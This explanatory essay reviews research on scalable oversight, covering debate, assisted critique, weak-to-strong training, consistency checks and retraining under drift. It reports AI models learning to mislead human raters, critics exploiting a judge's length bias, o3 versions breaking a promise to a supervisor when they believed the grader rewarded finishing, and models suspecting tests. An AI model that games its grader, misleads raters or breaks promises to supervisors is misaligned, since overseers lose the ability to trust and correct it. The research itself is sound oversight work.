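Approval rose under every judge, but accuracy rose only with true answers. These judges were all at least as large as the model they judged. In a harder case, with a judge less than half the model's size, accuracy fell to 46.5%.

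### Debate and critique

Optimists reply that the overseer doesn't have to work alone. Research on supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors is called scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment in which people had an unreliable chatbot as an assistant. They did substantially better with its help than they did alone, and substantially better than the chatbot did alone.

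The main hope is that recognising a flaw takes less skill than finding it. An overseer who could never have written a long proof may still be able to check line 40 once someone points to it. Debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, tries to make a strong model do the pointing:

1. Two copies of the strong model receive the same question, and each defends a different answer.
2. They exchange arguments for a fixed number of rounds, and each can attack what the other has written.
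3. A weaker judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
4. If the operator uses debate for training, the winner gets the reward.

This only helps if the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood, at least in front of that judge.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) used weaker models as judges to compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task when the consultant's answer was assigned at random. But consultancy is a weak baseline, since half the consultants were arguing for a wrong answer. When the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered the question directly.

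Debate may help human judges more than model judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy produced no gain. Results for model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be chance.

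An accuracy of 57.6% is only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing, but it might be enough for training. If the judges' mistakes were random and equally common in both directions, the factor 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋ in Gupta and Joshi's formula would be 0.15. Training would then need about 43 times as many verdicts as with perfect labels (roughly 1/0.15²). Before the debate, the factor would have been −0.17, so the same training would have pushed the model towards wrong answers. A weighted vote among several people reached 65.3% accuracy, which would reduce the number of verdicts needed to about 11 times as many as with perfect labels.

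That calculation assumes the mistakes are random, and there is evidence that they aren't. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments in a style meant to exploit a common bias, without changing the evidence in the story. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one model judge, so ordinary debates may show a smaller effect. They also rewrote only one side's arguments in each debate. In training, both debaters would probably learn the style, and the effects might cancel out unless the style helps false claims more than true ones.

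In assisted critique, a simpler form of help, one model answers, a second points out flaws, and the judge decides. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that on code and logic tasks, a single independent critique gave most of the benefit of a full debate, and further rounds of rebuttal added no measurable benefit. For the critique to help, the critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In two pairings where these conditions failed, the critique brought no gain, and the judge checked the answers much less often once it had a critique to read.

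*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has the two models work through their differences step by step instead of competing. The paper reports that this method beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judge but did slightly worse than debate with stronger judges. The comparison used one pair of models, so it only tentatively suggests that weak judges need a different kind of help.

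Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. According to *SLMJury* (2026), the variance of the error in a vote among K judges is proportional to

(1/K) · ε(1 − ε) · [1 + (K − 1)ρ],

where ε is each judge's error rate and ρ the correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0, nine judges are worth nine independent votes. If ρ is 0.44, they are worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.44), or about two, which is also what one study in Gupta and Joshi's review estimated for nine leading models. The best three-judge panel in *SLMJury* scored 89.61%, and the best single judge 89.55%.

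### Does the benefit last through training?

Most of these experiments measure a judge's verdicts on a model that isn't learning from them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the model does learn from the verdicts. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In ordinary training, the judge read the solution and decided whether the final answer was right. In debate training, a copy of the model first wrote a short critique of the solution. If the share of judge votes for the solution was r, the solver received a reward of r and the critic received 1 − r. The researchers used the true answers only to measure accuracy, not to train the model.

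With ordinary training, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined while the reward kept rising. With debate training, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. A model trained on true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap, or (74.7 − 72.6)/(77.3 − 72.6). The stability matters more than the two extra points, because an operator without true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

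This is the best result so far for the optimists, though it took careful balancing. Without a word limit, the critic soon won nearly every exchange by exploiting the judge's bias toward long answers. The researchers think this would be the default outcome of debate training with current models. They limited critiques to 50–150 words, but this also stops a critic from properly explaining a subtle error. Mathematics problems also have definite answers that a critic can point to, unlike much of the work that overseers struggle with.

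### Weak-to-strong training

A strong model may already know more than its overseer's labels say. Weak-to-strong training tries to bring out that knowledge without giving the overseer any help. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out the usual experiment in three steps:

1. Researchers train a small model on true labels. It plays the part of the weak overseer.
2. The small model labels new cases, and a large model trains on these labels, mistakes included.
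3. Another copy of the large model trains on true labels, which shows what it could have achieved.

The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − overseer) / (ceiling − overseer),

where the student is the large model from step 2 and the ceiling is the copy from step 3. If the overseer scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the PGR is 50%.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues introduced the idea in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model. The share rose to nearly 80% when training also rewarded GPT-4 for being confident in its own predictions. The method worked poorly for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, a task closer to what a chatbot's overseer does.

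A student model can outperform the teacher whose answers it learns to copy. Goel and colleagues argue that a model that starts at 60% accuracy can learn from a 70% teacher and reach 75% because the two have complementary knowledge. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists other explanations, such as the student's greater capacity or ending training before the student absorbs the teacher's errors. In all these cases, the student should filter out scattered mistakes better than mistakes that follow a simple pattern, because simple patterns are easy to learn. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) accordingly proposes choosing weak teachers by what the student inherits from them rather than by their accuracy.

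Drift causes two problems for weak-to-strong training. When the inputs change, a weak teacher can become confidently wrong, and *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that such labels can destabilise the student's learning. Its remedy is to learn which of the teacher's labels to trust. When the right answers change, which is called real drift, the strong model's own knowledge is out of date, and weak-to-strong training may draw out that old knowledge. After a change in a tax rate, for example, an overseer may correctly label the new rate as right while the model is confident in the old one. Training that rewards the model's confidence would make it harder to correct.

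### How wide a gap can oversight cross?

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) treats oversight as a contest between an overseer and a stronger model. It gives each side an Elo score, a rating used in chess to predict results, and examines how these scores relate to general ability across four games, including debate. It also studies nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next.

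A simple calculation shows why the number of steps matters. In the Elo system, a 400-point lead means a 91% chance of winning. Suppose that overseeing is easier than evading oversight, so that an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equally able model, and that the final model is 800 points more able than the first overseer. With one step, the overseer is 400 points behind and has a 9% chance of success. With two steps, each has a 50% chance, so the chance that both succeed is 25%. Four steps have a 76% chance each and 33% overall, but with eight steps the overall chance falls to 27%, because there are more chances to fail. If overseers have no advantage over equally able models, adding steps lowers the overall chance of success.

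A judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones may matter as well as the size of the gap between model and judge. In Wang's experiments, training exploited a judge's mistakes less deeply when the judge was better at this. Two planned comparisons went against the idea that a wider gap speeds up the exploitation, but 12 pairings of model and judge were too few to be conclusive.

### Looking for contradictions

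An overseer who can't tell whether an answer is right may still notice that two answers can't both be right. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr looked for such contradictions in areas where the truth is hard to establish. They found that a chess engine gave conflicting evaluations of equivalent positions, and that GPT-4 forecast a sports record would improve and then get worse, which a record can't do.

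If a model contradicts itself, its answers must be wrong by at least some minimum amount, as when two judges disagree. If it gives a 60% chance that a treatment works and a 55% chance that it doesn't, the two add up to 115%, so at least one of them is too high by 7.5 points or more.

But a model can be consistently wrong. One that gives the old tax rate however the question is worded passes every check. Like label-free detectors, these checks can't detect real drift that leaves the questions unchanged. Retraining a model to contradict itself less can also make its errors more consistent without correcting them.

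### When correction teaches the wrong lesson

Pessimists think retraining itself can do harm, because an overseer who rewards answers that look right will make the model better at producing such answers, whether or not they are correct.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues conclude that training on an imperfect reward led models to persuade human raters even when the models were wrong. For comparison, they trained models on question answering and programming with a reward for true correctness. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. In question answering, the models had learned to give right answers without convincing explanations, so raters often chose "unsure". An overseer who relied on approval could therefore have rejected the better model.

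A model might also learn something more general than persuasion, which is to work out what its grader rewards and do that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking. Behaviour alone usually doesn't reveal it, because a reward-seeking model and one that does what its developers want act alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers therefore separated the two:

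1. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. A second copy trained on documents that said the reverse.
2. Both copies then did a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needed it to finish.
3. The difference between the copies' rates of breaking the promise showed how much their behaviour depended on what they believed the grader rewarded.

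They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. Later versions also followed the grader's preference more often on neutral matters of coding style.

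This is strong evidence that reward-seeking grew during that run, but it was one run of one family of models, and most of the tasks were short. Training on invented documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't intend. The 9% figure is also partly encouraging, because the late version kept its promise nearly every time when it believed honesty would be rewarded. Overseers could presumably still correct it on anything they can check, but they can't count on the correction carrying over to work they can't check.

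Models also often suspect that they are being tested, which makes fixed test sets a weaker guide to how they behave in use. This belongs with the oversight problems in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026).

### Which parts of the loop survive?

The dispute looks different for each part of detect-and-retrain, because the parts ask different things of the overseer.

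Noticing a change is the least demanding task, because an operator can do it without knowing the right answers. The operator can compare a new version's answers with the old one's, count contradictions, or watch for a shift in what users ask. Højmark and colleagues suggest that their measure could serve as an early warning during training. But an operator can't detect a change in the right answers themselves until someone learns of it from outside.

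Telling whether a change is for the worse is harder, because approval can rise while accuracy falls. The overseer needs evidence other than their own impression of the answers. A few true labels would be enough, if experts can label a random sample at great expense or if some of the correct answers become known later. Without any true labels, the overseer can ask for a critique of both answers when the old and new versions disagree.

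Once the decision is made, restoring an earlier version takes no labels, if the operator has kept a copy. OpenAI rolled back its flattering update in 2025, after complaints had outweighed the good ratings. Restoring also removes whatever the model has learned from bad labels since that version, which further training might not. But it is difficult to choose which version to restore. In Kenton and colleagues' ordinary training run, the best version came before the decline, but finding it required the true answers. Restoring an old version also doesn't help if the world has changed, because that version will give the old tax rate too.

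Retraining depends most on the overseer, because every verdict can pass on the same mistake. Whether to risk retraining depends on how bad the current model is. Suppose good labels would raise accuracy by 4 points and consistently wrong ones would lower it by 18, as with the true answers and the smallest judge in Wang's table. Retraining is then worthwhile on average only if the chance of consistently wrong labels is below 4/(4 + 18), or 18%. If drift has made the model so much worse that good labels would recover 20 points, the limit rises to 20/(20 + 18), or 53%. An operator who can't check the labels should therefore keep a model that still works reasonably well, and risk retraining only when it has clearly gone out of date.

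### What evidence would settle the dispute?

The training experiments described here used questions whose right answers stayed the same, so they show whether weak overseers can improve a model but not whether they can keep one up to date. To test that, researchers could train a strong model on a task whose answers they know and the overseers don't. They would then change the rule that determines the right answers for some cases and compare three copies of the model. They would leave one copy unchanged, retrain another on verdicts from unaided overseers, and retrain the third on verdicts from overseers who had read a debate or critique.

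The researchers would score all three against the hidden answers, and continue long after approval had levelled off. They should repeat the test with weaker and weaker overseers, and on questions whose answers become known only later, such as forecasts, since results from mathematics may not carry over. Measuring reward-seeking before and after retraining would show whether the copies had learned the new rule or only what their overseers liked.

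If the copy with assisted overseers recovers from the change and stays ahead of the untouched copy as the gap in ability widens, the optimists are right that weak overseers can correct a strong model. If the overseers increasingly approve of that copy while its hidden score falls below the untouched copy's, operators would do better to leave such a model unchanged until they can get labels they trust.
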